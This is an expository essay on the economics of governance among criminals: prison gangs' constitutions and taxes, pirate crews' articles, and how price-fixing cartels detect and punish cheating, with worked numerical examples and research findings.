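A prison gang may beat a man who has done nothing wrong if that is the easiest way to keep the peace. Skarbek points out that the accused gets no hearing and may learn of a death sentence only when somebody tries to kill him.

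### La Nuestra Familia's constitution

Hispanic prisoners, mostly from northern California, formed La Nuestra Familia to resist the Mexican Mafia. A gang strong enough to punish its members can also rob them, and La Nuestra Familia addressed this danger in a written constitution. Most of the constitution's clauses discourage a recognizable form of cheating.

| Rule | Cheating it discourages |
|---|---|
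| One general commands up to ten captains, who command lieutenants and soldiers | Claiming authority one doesn't have, or playing one superior off against another |
| Only the general can declare war or make peace | Starting a war for private reasons and leaving others to fight it |
| The captains can remove a general who acts against the gang's interests | Using the gang's money or men for the general's own ends |
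| Members may not harm one another without authority | Settling private quarrels by force |
| Members may not lie about their rank or spread false rumours about each other | Obtaining obedience by fraud, or destroying a rival with a false charge |
| Members must put the gang before money, drugs and women | Keeping profits that belong to everyone |
| Membership lasts for life, and released members must keep helping those inside | Accepting protection in prison and leaving without paying for it |
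| Traitors, deserters and cowards face death | Informing, changing sides, or hiding while others fight |

The clause on lifelong membership addresses a commitment problem. A prisoner needs protection now but can repay it mainly after his release, when he can earn money but no longer needs help. If he could leave the gang on release, it would have little reason to protect him in prison. Any free member who may return to prison has reason to keep paying.

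The clause on removing the general is harder to enforce, because no court stands above him and the first captain to complain may be killed unless the other captains back him. A written rule helps them act together, because each captain knows what the rest will regard as an abuse. The gang removed a general, Robert Sosa, in the early 1980s, and later divided the top job among several men. But the rule works only while the captains are independent of the general, as most members of Palermo's commission were of Riina before he won them over.

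Written rules gave prosecutors evidence that the organization existed and how it worked. American mafiosi banned written records to avoid that risk, but a prison gang has more need of them. Its members live in several prisons, new ones arrive constantly, and the authorities can stop leaders from talking to them, so an unwritten rule would soon exist in many versions. Members who have had to memorize the written rules also can't claim not to know them. Many members were serving long sentences and had less to fear from another conviction. Pirate crews also wrote down their articles, although a captured copy could help convict and hang them.

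### How a prisoner taxes a man who is free

The Mexican Mafia has extended its rules to people outside prison. Legal Insurrection's *An Odd Case in Governance* (2011), which relays an economist's summary of Skarbek's research, puts the gang's full membership at perhaps 150 to 300. Yet the gang taxes hundreds of southern California street gangs, many of them larger than itself, at 10% to 30% of their revenue.

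*Governance and Prison Gangs* (Skarbek 2011) uses federal indictments and other court documents to explain how prison gangs make and enforce rules. The Mexican Mafia has great power over inmates in the Los Angeles county jails, so it can demand payment from Hispanic drug dealers, who expect to be jailed there sooner or later. A dealer who refuses to pay can be beaten or stabbed when he arrives. If his whole street gang refuses, prisoners may attack any of its members.

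Let q be the chance that a dealer goes to jail this year. A sentence costs him C if he is in good standing with the gang and a larger amount, D, if he isn't. Ignoring anything that happens to him on the street, he will pay a tax of up to

q × (D − C).

With q = 0.3, C = $60,000 and D = $100,000, the limit is $12,000, or 24% of revenue for a dealer who takes in $50,000 a year. The gang doesn't have to send anyone to find him, because the police will eventually bring him to it.

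In return the gang provides some of the services that a Sicilian mafioso sells. It enforces deals, protects dealers' property and settles disputes between Hispanic street gangs. Skarbek argues that the tax gives the gang a reason to do so, since it collects more when dealers are not robbing and shooting each other. In 1993 it ordered Hispanic gangs to stop drive-by shootings, which drew in the police. The gang's power outside prison depends on its power inside. Black and white prisoners belong to other groups, so it has little hold over black or white dealers.

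This explanation treats the drug trade as if there were no state. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing (2016) objects in *Counterproductive punishment* that prison gangs depend on the state to arrest and deliver the people they will govern. The calculation above, a simplified version of his model, shows how a crackdown can strengthen the gang even if it reduces crime. If the crackdown raises every dealer's chance of jail from 0.3 to 0.4, the most a dealer will pay the gang rises from $12,000 to $16,000. Longer sentences and overcrowding have a similar effect if they make the gang's protection more valuable.

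The result changes if the police concentrate on dealers who pay the gang. Suppose those dealers face a 0.4 chance of jail, while dealers who refuse still face 0.3. A dealer who refuses then expects to lose $30,000, and one who pays expects to lose $24,000 plus the tax, so the limit on the tax falls to $6,000. But the police rarely know who has paid. Lessing therefore favours making punishment more certain but shorter, which reduces the value of protection in prison.

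One researcher found that in California, São Paulo and El Salvador, the prison population grew rapidly before gangs expanded their power on the street. In Nicaragua, which aimed its repression at the most violent groups, the prison population grew modestly and gangs did not expand their power in this way. An FBI agent whose ten-year investigation of a Texas prison gang ended in three life sentences said, "I think I've made them stronger."

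El Salvador has since become the hardest case for this argument. From 2022 the government arrested more than 80,000 people with little attempt to separate gang members from others. It jailed many innocent people, and hundreds of prisoners died in custody, but the gangs lost their hold on the streets. This can fit Lessing's model, which predicts that harsher prisons strengthen a gang only if it can still protect and punish people inside them. The government isolated leaders and tightly restricted contact with the outside. The result suggests that gangs' control of the prisons matters more than the number of prisoners.

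### The PCC's courts and account books

Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC, or First Command of the Capital) governs far more people than any American prison gang. Prisoners in São Paulo state founded it in 1993, a year after military police killed 111 inmates while putting down a riot at Carandiru prison. In their founding statute, they called on prisoners to stay united to prevent another such massacre, and declared an alliance with the Comando Vermelho (Red Command), Rio de Janeiro's main gang. By 2018 the PCC had about 29,000 members and controlled more than 135 prisons in São Paulo state.

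The PCC killed its rivals to win control of the prisons. After an internal coup in 2002, its new leader, Marcos Camacho, known as Marcola, replaced the founders' personal rule with posts that members take in turn. The gang also moved towards milder punishments and formal trials. Imprisoned leaders sit as a jury and hear witnesses, victims and people who speak for the accused. An accuser who fails to prove his case may be punished, which discourages false charges. Residents of poor districts, including many who have nothing to do with crime, also bring disputes to these courts.

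*Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) analysed hundreds of PCC documents that police had seized in 2012. Over five months, the gang supplied about 500 dealers with 550 kilograms of crack and 90 kilograms of powder cocaine on credit, to be paid for after they sold it. The credit totalled roughly $3.2 million, or $6,400 per dealer. Dealers had an obvious incentive to keep the money, but losses from unpaid debts seem to have been smaller than the gang's 30.7% markup. The gang spent the proceeds mainly on more drugs and on benefits for members, such as buses that took families to distant prisons.

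The PCC's usual penalty for not paying was suspension. Lessing and Denyer Willis think this was enough because the gang had a reputation for fairness. Suppose one dealer in ten is a cheat. If the gang suspends 90% of the cheats and only 1% of the honest dealers, about 91% of suspended dealers are cheats, and other criminals should avoid them. If it suspends dealers at random, only 10% of suspended dealers are cheats, so a suspension doesn't help others identify them. The PCC gave dealers more time to pay after an arrest or other bad luck, and its files on members could include a phone number to call for details of a past case.

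But a suspended dealer also knew he could face worse punishment, since he might one day be in a prison that the PCC ran. The documents record one execution, and others may be recorded in files the police didn't find. The documents also cover about a year and leave out the city of São Paulo. Lessing and Denyer Willis reply that the gang uses mild penalties even where it could easily use force. That shows restraint, but it doesn't show whether people obey out of respect or fear.

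The PCC banned unauthorized killings in the districts it controlled, and São Paulo state's murder rate fell by about 75% from its peak around 2000. The gang probably caused part of this fall. A man with a grievance had to take it to the gang's court instead of shooting someone and setting off a cycle of retaliation. Biderman and colleagues compared neighbourhoods before and after the gang arrived and found that its arrival reduced murders. It did not cause the whole fall, because Brazil also tightened its gun laws in 2003 and the state's policing changed.

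The same control also lets the PCC start violence. In May 2006 it attacked police, buses and banks and started riots in more than 90 prisons at once. São Paulo came to a standstill for four days, until officials met Marcola.

The PCC and its rivals have no court above them to enforce their agreements, which have been much less reliable than the PCC's internal rules. As the PCC expanded across Brazil, it came into conflict with local gangs allied to the Comando Vermelho, and its own alliance with the Comando Vermelho collapsed in 2016. On 1 January 2017, one of those local gangs killed dozens of prisoners in Manaus, many of them PCC members, and the PCC took revenge in another prison days later. Brazilian media reported a new truce in early 2025, but it broke down within months. The leaders of both gangs wanted better conditions for jailed bosses, but for the truce to last they also had to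 make distant allies stop fighting over drug routes and neighbourhoods.

The internal courts have also had trouble judging the gang's leader. Brazilian newspapers reported that in early 2024 three senior members turned on Marcola after prosecutors used a recording of him calling one of them a psychopath. They regarded his remark as informing. The leadership sided with Marcola, expelled his accusers and sentenced them to death.

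### How much do gangs control?

Large prison systems don't always produce gangs that command their members. The criminologist R. V. Gundur interviewed former prisoners in Texas about the Tangos, groups of Hispanic men from the same city who banded together because they were tired of the older gangs' demands. A Tango member helps the others in a fight, but he has no general to obey and can drop out when he goes home. These groups became some of the largest in Texas. Prisoners in a big system evidently need protection, but can get it without a constitution or a lifelong oath.

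The criminologists David Pyrooz and Scott Decker tested the governance theory in *Competing for Control* (2019), using interviews with 802 men leaving Texas prisons in 2016, about half of them gang members. The men described gangs that influenced prison life but were far from running it. Prisoners outside the gangs also traded contraband, and many members had left their gangs, often without the violence threatened in the oath.

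Texas may be a poor place to look for strong gangs, because the state has long kept confirmed members of several gangs in solitary confinement. The interviews also missed leaders who will never be released. But the interviews are still a better guide to ordinary prisoners' experience than indictments, which prosecutors write about the most organized groups they can find.

Skarbek's central point about reputation, that prisoners rely on groups when they can't learn one another's records, holds up well and fits the comparisons with women's and English prisons. His explanation of the Mexican Mafia's tax also holds up, with Lessing's correction that the state helps to set the rate. The theory explains less well what sort of group will form, since Texas has produced both strict hierarchies and the less hierarchical Tangos.

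The evidence also doesn't show that gangs make prisons safer. Prison killings and riots have declined since the 1970s, but prison management also improved, and Skarbek says there isn't enough data to separate its effect from that of gangs. He claims only that a large, mixed prison is less violent with gangs than it would be without them, but nobody has observed the same prison under both conditions. California came closest to an experiment after 2011, when it reduced its prison population and sent many offenders to county jails instead. Skarbek's impression is that conflict between gangs eased in the prisons, while people who lived and worked in the system told him that gangs were becoming more important in the jails.

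## Why did pirate crews obey their articles?

Unlike a prisoner, who cannot walk away from the gang that governs him, a pirate could leave his crew if he got hold of a second ship. In 1719 Captain Bartholomew Roberts and 40 of his men set out in a small sloop to chase a merchant vessel off the coast of South America. While they were away, his lieutenant, Walter Kennedy, sailed off with the pirates' ship and a captured Portuguese vessel that had carried 40,000 gold coins. The men left with Roberts then drew up articles, written rules that each of them signed and swore to keep. They excluded Irishmen because Kennedy was Irish.

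In his *General History of the Pyrates*, published in the 1720s, an unknown writer who called himself Captain Charles Johnson wondered how an oath could bind men who had already defied every other law. The pirate captain Bartholomew Roberts, he wrote, relied instead on each man's interest in keeping the company together. The economist Peter Leeson built a theory of pirate government on this idea in *An-arrgh-chy* (2007). His paper mainly covers pirates from about 1690 to 1730, whose crews averaged about 80 men.

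### Why pirates could elect their captain

Most pirates had worked on merchant ships. A typical merchant ship belonged to a dozen or more investors who stayed ashore, and once it had sailed they could not stop the crew from neglecting it, eating the stores or stealing the cargo. They therefore gave the captain control over food, work, pay and punishment, which could legally include beatings, and often gave him a small share in the ship.

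Some captains used this power to cut rations or withhold wages for their own profit. Sailors could sue, and sometimes won, but they rarely had an impartial witness. One court cleared a captain who had beaten a man with a rope an inch and a half thick for swearing. Mutiny was dangerous because the first man to rebel might find that his shipmates had lost their nerve. Historians know of fewer than 60 mutinies on English and American merchant ships between 1700 and 1750, and only half succeeded. About a third of the successful mutineers turned to piracy. Leeson cautions that life on merchant ships was not exceptionally cruel for its time, but several pirates facing execution blamed their merchant captains.

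Pirates stole their ships, so the men on board were also the owners. If merchant sailors had elected their captain, they might have chosen a lax one at the investors' expense. Pirates who chose a lax captain would lose plunder themselves, so they could safely hold elections.

Like pirate ships, privateers (private warships licensed to raid enemy shipping) carried large crews, paid them in shares of the plunder and had them sign articles. But courts would enforce privateers' agreements, investors ashore owned the ships, and the crews did not elect their captains. This suggests that shares and written rules suited plundering whether or not it was legal, while elections depended on who owned the ship.

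### What Roberts's men signed

Under Roberts's articles, every man had a vote on important matters and an equal claim to fresh food and liquor, unless the crew voted to ration them. The articles forbade gambling for money and bringing a woman or a boy aboard, probably because both led to fights. Nobody could strike a shipmate. Two men who could not settle a quarrel went ashore with the quartermaster and fought with pistols, then with cutlasses if both missed, until one drew blood.

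The penalty for cheating the company of even a dollar's worth of plunder was marooning. The crew left the offender on a deserted coast with a gun, a little shot, some powder and a bottle of water. If he had robbed only a shipmate, they slit his nose and ears and put him ashore somewhere inhabited. The penalty for deserting the ship, or one's post in battle, was marooning or death.

Suppose a crew of 80 takes plunder worth £8,630 and one man loses a leg. The articles give him 800 dollars (about £180) from the common fund, which leaves £8,450 to divide.

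| Rank | Men | Shares each | Pay each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain and quartermaster | 2 | 2 | £200 |
| Master, boatswain and gunner | 3 | 1½ | £150 |
| Other officers | 4 | 1¼ | £125 |
| Everyone else | 71 | 1 | £100 |

There are 84.5 shares in all, so each is worth £100. An experienced merchant sailor earned between £15 and £33 a year. Officers had little reason to rob the crew when they could lose a well-paid post, and ordinary men had little reason to envy them. Other crews paid their captains even less. The 1724 articles of John Phillips's crew, reproduced in *Misson ii Pirate Code B* (DeFalco, 2017), gave the captain one and a half shares.

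The same numbers explain the harsh penalty for theft. A man who hid £10 of gold would gain nearly all of it, while each ordinary shipmate would lose only a little over two shillings. No single victim would have much reason to risk a fight over so little, so the whole crew had to commit to punishing the thief.

A man who lost a limb could no longer earn a living at sea, so the promise of injury payments encouraged men to fight. Another article forbade talk of disbanding until each man had made £1,000. Making that much would take ten prizes like the one above, so a man who cheated usually had future shares to lose.

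### Who made the officers obey?

The captain had absolute command when the ship was chasing a target or fighting, because there was no time to vote. At other times the quartermaster had more say. He gave out food, took charge of plunder and punished minor offences, while a jury of the crew decided serious cases and disputes about what the articles meant. The crew elected both officers and could remove either.

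Pirates guarded this division closely. When three captains borrowed fine clothes from the plunder to impress women ashore without first asking the quartermaster, their crews were furious. The crews argued that captains who got away with this would soon take whatever they liked. The quartermaster's discretion was limited too. The articles fixed the shares, and crews auctioned anything they couldn't divide, so he could not favour a friend by undervaluing a jewel.

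Crews did remove their officers. *The Invisible Hook* (2009), another article by Leeson, gives several examples. Crews deposed Benjamin Hornigold for refusing to plunder English ships, Charles Vane for what they saw as cowardice, and Edward England for sparing people who had resisted. In 1691 a crew marooned its quartermaster, Samuel Burgess, for cheating over food.

A merchant captain could call on the courts and the navy, but a deposed pirate captain had nobody to appeal to. His only gunmen were the crew who had voted him out, whereas a Sicilian boss could send his own gunmen against other bosses on the commission. Voting also removed the danger that made mutiny so rare, because each man could see how many others agreed with him before anyone had to fight.

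Every man had to agree to the articles before a voyage, and anyone who objected could look for another crew. Everyone therefore knew the rules, and a man who broke them could expect little sympathy, though agreeing at the start did not remove the temptation to cheat later.

It was also hard to steal unnoticed on a crowded ship. On Sam Bellamy's *Whydah*, the money lay in unguarded chests between decks, but nobody could take any without the quartermaster's permission. Some crews searched men at random. Laziness was harder to detect, because nobody could tell whether a man was fighting as hard as he could. A share of the plunder gave him some reason to try, and crews added bonuses. On one ship, the first man to sight a prize received the best pair of pistols aboard.

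Signing the articles also bound a man to the crew. His signature was evidence of piracy, a hanging offense, so he could not easily go home and claim that he had never joined. This compromising information endangered the whole crew, because one captured document could help convict everyone who had signed it. Roberts's men threw theirs overboard before they could be caught with it.

Signing the articles also did not stop prisoners from testifying to save themselves. After Kennedy deserted, the authorities in Scotland arrested 17 of the men who had left with him. Two gave evidence, and nine of the others were hanged. Kennedy later named eight or ten shipmates but was still executed in London in 1721.

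### Why the Mafia has bosses

Pirate captains had less power over their crews than Mafia bosses have over their soldiers. A Mafia boss can have a soldier killed for disobedience, but a pirate captain could enrage his crew just by borrowing a coat. Leeson and Rogers (2012), in *Organizing Crime*, attribute this difference to how easily competitors can enter each business.

One man with a gun can sell protection in a Sicilian town. If 1,000 men want to do so, they may compete and drive down the price. They can earn more by agreeing to limit competition, but somebody has to punish those who break the agreement. If every member can kill suspected cheats, a single mistake may start a war, so it is safer to leave the killing to one boss, although he can also use his power to rob his own men.

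A pirate needed a ship, cannon, sailing experience, some idea of where to find merchant vessels, and companions. If the smallest workable crew has five men, 1,000 would-be pirates can form at most 200 crews. Leeson and Rogers estimate that at the peak of piracy, about 2,400 pirates formed only about 30 crews of average size. With so few competitors and such a large ocean, pirates had little to gain from agreeing to limit competition, so they had little reason to put up with a boss.

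Leeson and Rogers argue that pirates had enough contact with one another to organize, since many lived together between voyages on the island of New Providence in the Bahamas, where they could have negotiated openly. More than 70% of English-speaking pirates active between 1716 and 1726 were also connected to one of three captains.

They also cite the heroin trade, which is harder to enter than protection because it requires skilled chemists and foreign suppliers. When Sicilian mafiosi moved into heroin in the 1970s, their bosses let them choose their own partners, even outside the Mafia. But this evidence is mixed, because Riina was gathering power over the Palermo families in the same years.

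The privateers Leeson describes pose a bigger problem because they needed the same ships, guns and crews as pirates, yet their captains were autocrats. High entry costs alone therefore can't produce a democratic crew. Joint ownership seems to explain more of how pirates governed themselves on board. Ease of entry may better explain why pirates never formed a commission to divide up the sea.

### Were pirate crews really so orderly?

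Much of this account depends on Johnson. *A General History of the Pyrates*, an online introduction to his book, notes that few records by pirates survive, and that Johnson mixed facts from trials and newspapers with much fiction. Johnson had not seen Roberts's original articles and took their substance from what captured pirates said. He suspected that the missing articles were worse than the ones he printed.

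Leeson acknowledges that Johnson made errors and invented some episodes, but says that leading historians of piracy consider Johnson reliable on facts. Leeson also uses trial records, colonial letters and the memoirs of released captives.

Historians also object to how Leeson reads these sources. Commonplace's *Capitalists of the Caribbean*, a review of his book on pirates, criticizes him for starting with an economic explanation and then looking for evidence to support it. In *'Piratical Schemes and Contracts'*, a doctoral thesis on the articles, Edward Fox argues that pirates were less equal and less democratic than their reputation suggests, and that they copied nearly all their customs from lawful society. The copying does little damage to Leeson's theory, because borrowed rules can still be self-enforcing, and Leeson himself found similar articles on privateers. Fox's doubts about equality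 and democracy matter more, because the theory depends on crews being able to overrule their officers.

Captives who joined under threat are also a problem for a theory based on consent. In *The calculus of piratical consent* (2009), Leeson calls the articles genuine social contracts, but a captive who signs to avoid a beating has not meaningfully consented. Leeson answers that many "forced" men were volunteers who wanted an excuse in case of capture. According to the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), pirates even staged scenes of willing recruits being dragged aboard. C4SS, a website that also discusses his book, adds that although conscripts received no plunder, pirates generally preferred volunteers because unwilling men undermined the agreement. Nobody knows how many captives were pretending, since all of them had the same reason to claim they had been forced.

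Equality aboard pirate ships did not extend to everyone. In *The Invisible Hook*, Leeson calls pirates' treatment of black sailors "far from consistent". Some crews gave black men a vote and a full share, some traded in slaves, and some did both. He explains the better treatment by self-interest. In the crew of 80 described above, keeping one man as a slave instead of paying him a share would raise everyone else's share from £100 to about £101, but if he escaped and led the navy to the ship, they might all hang. The same reasoning does not apply to captives whom pirates meant to sell rather than keep aboard, and Kennedy's men gave away several Africans along with the Portuguese ship.

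Roberts's crew shows how unevenly pirates applied their rules. When Harry Glasby and two other men deserted, a jury was about to condemn all three when one juror, Valentine Ashplant, drew his pistols and swore to die with Glasby if the others condemned him. The jury acquitted Glasby, but the crew shot the other two men, who had no friend on the jury to defend them.

Roberts also gained more power than the articles allowed. He won the support of half a dozen of the toughest men, who might have competed with him for the command, by making them a private council. When a drunken sailor insulted him, Roberts killed the man on the spot. The victim's friend Jones cursed Roberts, who ran him through with a sword. Jones survived and beat Roberts. The crew decided that the captain's dignity needed protection and sentenced Jones to two lashes from every man aboard, but Johnson records no punishment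 for Roberts. Leeson concedes that elections could not prevent every abuse.

Jones took his revenge by conspiring to leave with Thomas Anstis, who commanded the crew's second vessel and resented getting the worst of the plunder. One night they slipped away with about 70 men. Such splits were common. The historian Marcus Rediker, in a text reposted by Weapons and Warfare, writes that men who disliked a newly elected captain sometimes drew up new articles and sailed off. He thinks this made individual crews unstable but spread the same customs between crews. The possibility that men would leave also discouraged captains from mistreating them, but it made an oath to stay together less binding when a second ship was available.

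Few crews lasted more than two or three years, so there is little evidence of whether their articles could have lasted longer. These short careers don't prove that the articles failed, because the navy was hunting pirates and by the 1720s was regularly bringing them to the gallows. But some of Roberts's men were already plotting to depose him when he died fighting a warship off West Africa in February 1722, little more than two years after they had signed their articles.

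## How do price-fixing firms catch and punish cheats?

Firms in a price-fixing cartel secretly agree on prices, volumes or customers, but they can rarely watch one another as closely as pirates on a crowded ship could. Their factories may be on different continents, and a sales manager can break the agreement with one phone call to a customer.

Suppose a chemical costs 70 cents a pound to make and the firms have agreed to charge $1.20, so each earns 50 cents a pound. A firm that secretly sells to a rival's customer at $1.10 earns 40 cents on every extra pound, while still charging its own customers $1.20. If every firm does this, they soon drive the price back towards 70 cents.

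The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the main difficulty is finding out who has cheated. Once the other firms discover a price cut, they match it, and the cheat no longer gains from it. Firms that are slow to notice cuts have to settle for a price only a little above the competitive one, so that no firm gains much by undercutting.

### What delay does to the threat

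The earlier condition for keeping a deal assumed that the victim notices cheating at once. Suppose instead that it stays hidden for L rounds. The cheat receives T in each of those rounds and P ever after, which is worth

T(1 − δᴸ) / (1 − δ) + δᴸP / (1 − δ).

Keeping the deal is still worth R / (1 − δ). That is at least as much when

δᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The minimum discount factor is 0.50 if the others catch the cheat after one round, 0.71 after two, 0.84 after four and 0.94 after twelve. A firm with a discount factor of 0.8 will keep the agreement if its rivals need three rounds to catch it, but not if they need four. If a round is a month, this firm would keep the agreement if its rivals saw quarterly sales figures, but not if they saw only annual ones.

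### Cheating or bad luck?

Price cuts are hard to hide from rivals when many customers receive them. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one cut, its chance of hearing about at least one is 63% when 100 customers receive cuts and more than 99.99% when 1,000 do. A cheat will therefore offer discounts to a few large customers. Stigler predicted that firms would keep to their agreements better when selling to small buyers or to governments, which open sealed bids in public and so show every firm what its rivals bid.

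Customers make poor informants of secret discounts. A buyer may reveal a discount in the hope that other sellers will match it, but he will stop if he just loses the discount. He may also invent a discount. Stigler concluded that firms have to look for customers changing suppliers, since a price cut that wins no business doesn't benefit the cheat. This is difficult in construction, where a customer may buy only one building.

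Customers also change suppliers for ordinary reasons, so a firm that loses some can't be sure a rival is cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 or more is suspicious, but it would happen about one time in twelve with a fair die. Losing 400 out of 1,000 would be almost impossible. A firm that waited long enough could be equally sure that a rival was cheating, but the rival would profit in the meantime.

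The temptation to cheat also depends on how many firms and customers there are. In Stigler's calculations, quadrupling the number of customers roughly halves the percentage by which a cheat can raise its sales at one rival's expense without arousing suspicion. Cheating is more tempting when there are more rivals, because the cheat can take a few customers from each. This helps explain why New York's 300 or so rubbish carters relied on the Mafia to keep order.

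### Price wars when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. The price falls if a firm secretly produces more than agreed, but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time before colluding again.

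In this model every firm keeps the agreement, so weak demand causes all the price wars. The firms know this but still respond to low prices with a price war, because otherwise each could overproduce without risking one, and the agreement would collapse.

In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, so the firms collude for an average of 40 weeks before each ten-week war. Using the same payoffs as before, a firm earns 3 in a normal week and 1 in a week of war, or 2.6 on average. Ignoring discounting, a war costs it 1.6 a week compared with that average, or 16 in total. Cheating for a week brings in an extra 2, so it doesn't pay if it raises the chance of a war by more than 12.5 percentage points, from 2.5% to above 15%. The wars also cost each firm a fifth of what it would gain from colluding without interruption.

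These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. If the model is right about the railways, their repeated price wars were part of how the agreement worked, and it would have been wrong to take them as proof of healthy competition.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of many earlier studies, found that price wars also often break out because firms disagree about how to change their agreement when conditions change. When the pipe maker Løgstør refused the terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB, prices in major markets fell by 20%, but the producers kept meeting.

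### The lysine scorecards

Firms that can get better information have less need to start a price war when the market price falls. The best-known example is the lysine cartel. Lysine is a feed additive that helps pigs and poultry grow, and its five main producers fixed its price from the early 1990s until mid-1995. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how the cartel worked, drawing mainly on the European Commission's findings.

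Two of the producers, Ajinomoto and Sewon, wanted to give each firm its own territory. Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American company, persuaded the others to set a sales quota for each firm instead. The worldwide quotas for 1992 were 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto, 48,000 for ADM, 37,000 for Kyowa, 20,500 for Sewon and 6,000 for Cheil. In July 1992 the firms also agreed to charge $1.05 a pound by the end of September and $1.20 by the end of December.

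Buyers negotiated privately with each lysine producer, so no producer could check what the others charged. Tonnage was easier to track. Each company phoned or mailed its sales figures to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who prepared monthly "scorecards" and distributed them at quarterly meetings. The producers used a trade association as cover for meeting. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs.

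The quotas mattered more to ADM than the prices. Its executive Terrance Wilson told the others in March 1994 that if he was sure of selling 67,000 tons that year at the agreed prices, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for." Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, quote this remark from a recording of the meeting. At a meeting the following January, his colleague Mark Whitacre reported sales of 68,334 tons, 2% above the 67,000.

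Some of the reports were false. Cheil later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, whose employee kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons of sales from the group's auditors. An internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Even so, Harrington and Skrzypacz judge the agreement largely successful. The hidden sales came to less than 5% of Ajinomoto's 1992 quota, so the reports may have limited cheating without preventing it.

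The producers' checks on one another did not protect them from Whitacre, who was helping the FBI. Investigators secretly recorded meetings. Griffin, a Justice Department official, later used the tapes in a speech to lawyers on how international price-fixing cartels start, operate and hide (Griffin 2000).

### Why firms compensate one another

A cartel can punish a cheat without starting a price war by making any firm that sells extra buy the same amount from a rival. In the earlier example, a firm makes a chemical for 70 cents a pound and secretly sells an extra pound for $1.10. If it has to buy that pound at the agreed price of $1.20 from the rival whose customer it took, it loses 10 cents instead of making 40, and the rival still earns its usual 50 cents. If the firm instead kept to the agreed price and sold the extra pound by luck, it would buy and sell that pound at $1.20 and neither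 gain nor lose. The rule therefore punishes cheating but not luck, and the firms don't have to work out which one led to the extra sale.

A price war hurts every firm in a cartel, but Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) show that the threat of one may not deter cheating. Suppose two firms can see each other's sales but not each other's prices, in a market where total sales are fixed. They agree to start a war if either firm's share exceeds 70%, and each has a 5% chance of passing 70% by luck. If one cuts its price slightly, its own chance may rise to 6% while its rival's falls to 4%. The chance of a war is still 10%, so the threat gives neither firm a reason to avoid small cuts. To deter them, the cartel has to punish the firm that sold too much.

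A firm that has oversold can reduce the compensation it owes by under-reporting its sales. If all the firms know that customers bought 185,000 tons and the reports add up to 181,500, somebody must have lied. The firms don't know who, but they can threaten to stop colluding whenever the totals fail to match, and this keeps them all honest if they value future profits enough. Usually nobody knows the true total, and a 2% shortfall could easily be due to weak demand. In their 2011 paper, Harrington and Skrzypacz show that honest reporting is still possible in this case if demand does not vary too much.

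Compensation still depends on harsher threats. A firm pays its rivals only because refusing, or being caught lying, would put its future profits at risk.

Citric acid producers, including ADM, used much the same method from 1991 to 1995. They reported monthly to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, and independent Swiss auditors checked the figures. In November 1991 they determined that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 had applied the same idea to countries, which paid $4 into a common fund for every ton above their quota and received $2 for every ton below it.

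Stigler called fixed market shares probably the most efficient way to stop secret price cuts, but added that they are easy for the authorities to detect because output records and payments between competitors leave traces. Cartel members commonly compensate a rival by buying its product, perhaps because this looks more like ordinary business than sending it a cheque.

### How long do these agreements last?

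Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international price-fixing cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least seven. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) found an average duration of 6.15 years among 490 cases that US prosecutors brought between 1961 and 2013. In their 2006 review, the average was about five years, though many of the agreements it covered broke up within a year and a few lasted for decades.

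Of the 81 international agreements, 49 ended because of investigations that did not begin with a member's request for amnesty, and 17 ended because a member asked for amnesty. Growing competition from outsiders ended seven, and cheating was the main cause in only six. The cause was unclear in the other two. Many agreements survived cheating, which the other members often tolerated. Outsiders could be harder to deal with. Chinese producers raised their share of the world vitamin B6 market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the firms that had been fixing the price abandoned their agreement.

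Levenstein and Suslow then compared the yearly risk of a breakup for agreements with and without certain features. In the table, 1 means no difference, and 0.14 means about one seventh of the risk. "Collapse from within" covers cheating, outside competition and members' requests for amnesty.

| Feature | Share of the 81 that had it | Relative risk of collapse from within | Relative risk that the authorities end it |
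|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for sales above or below quota | 33% | 0.14 | not estimated |
| Active help from a trade association | 31% | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Retaliation against a suspected cheat | 19% | 4.11 | 0.39 |
| Division of territories or customers | 80% | 0.59 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

Trade associations seem to help firms settle disputes, but they also attract attention and leave records. Retaliation seems to help less with disputes, but it may also be less likely to expose the cartel. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that a price war looks like competition, so customers complain less and the authorities are less likely to investigate.

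The patterns in the table may not be cause and effect. Firms that trust one another are more likely to agree on compensation, and firms that retaliate may already be close to breaking up. The researchers also counted a feature if it appeared at any time in an agreement's life. Long-lived agreements had more time to adopt compensation, which could make it look more useful than it was. They also had more time to retaliate, so this way of counting would, if anything, understate the link between retaliation and collapse. Only 32 agreements collapsed from within, a small number for estimates of this kind.

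The findings on patience fit the theory fairly well. An international agreement was about 3.4 times as likely to collapse from within when one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments. Such a firm is likely to put little weight on future profits. General interest rates made no clear difference in the international sample, but in the larger American sample, breakups were more common when real interest rates were high.

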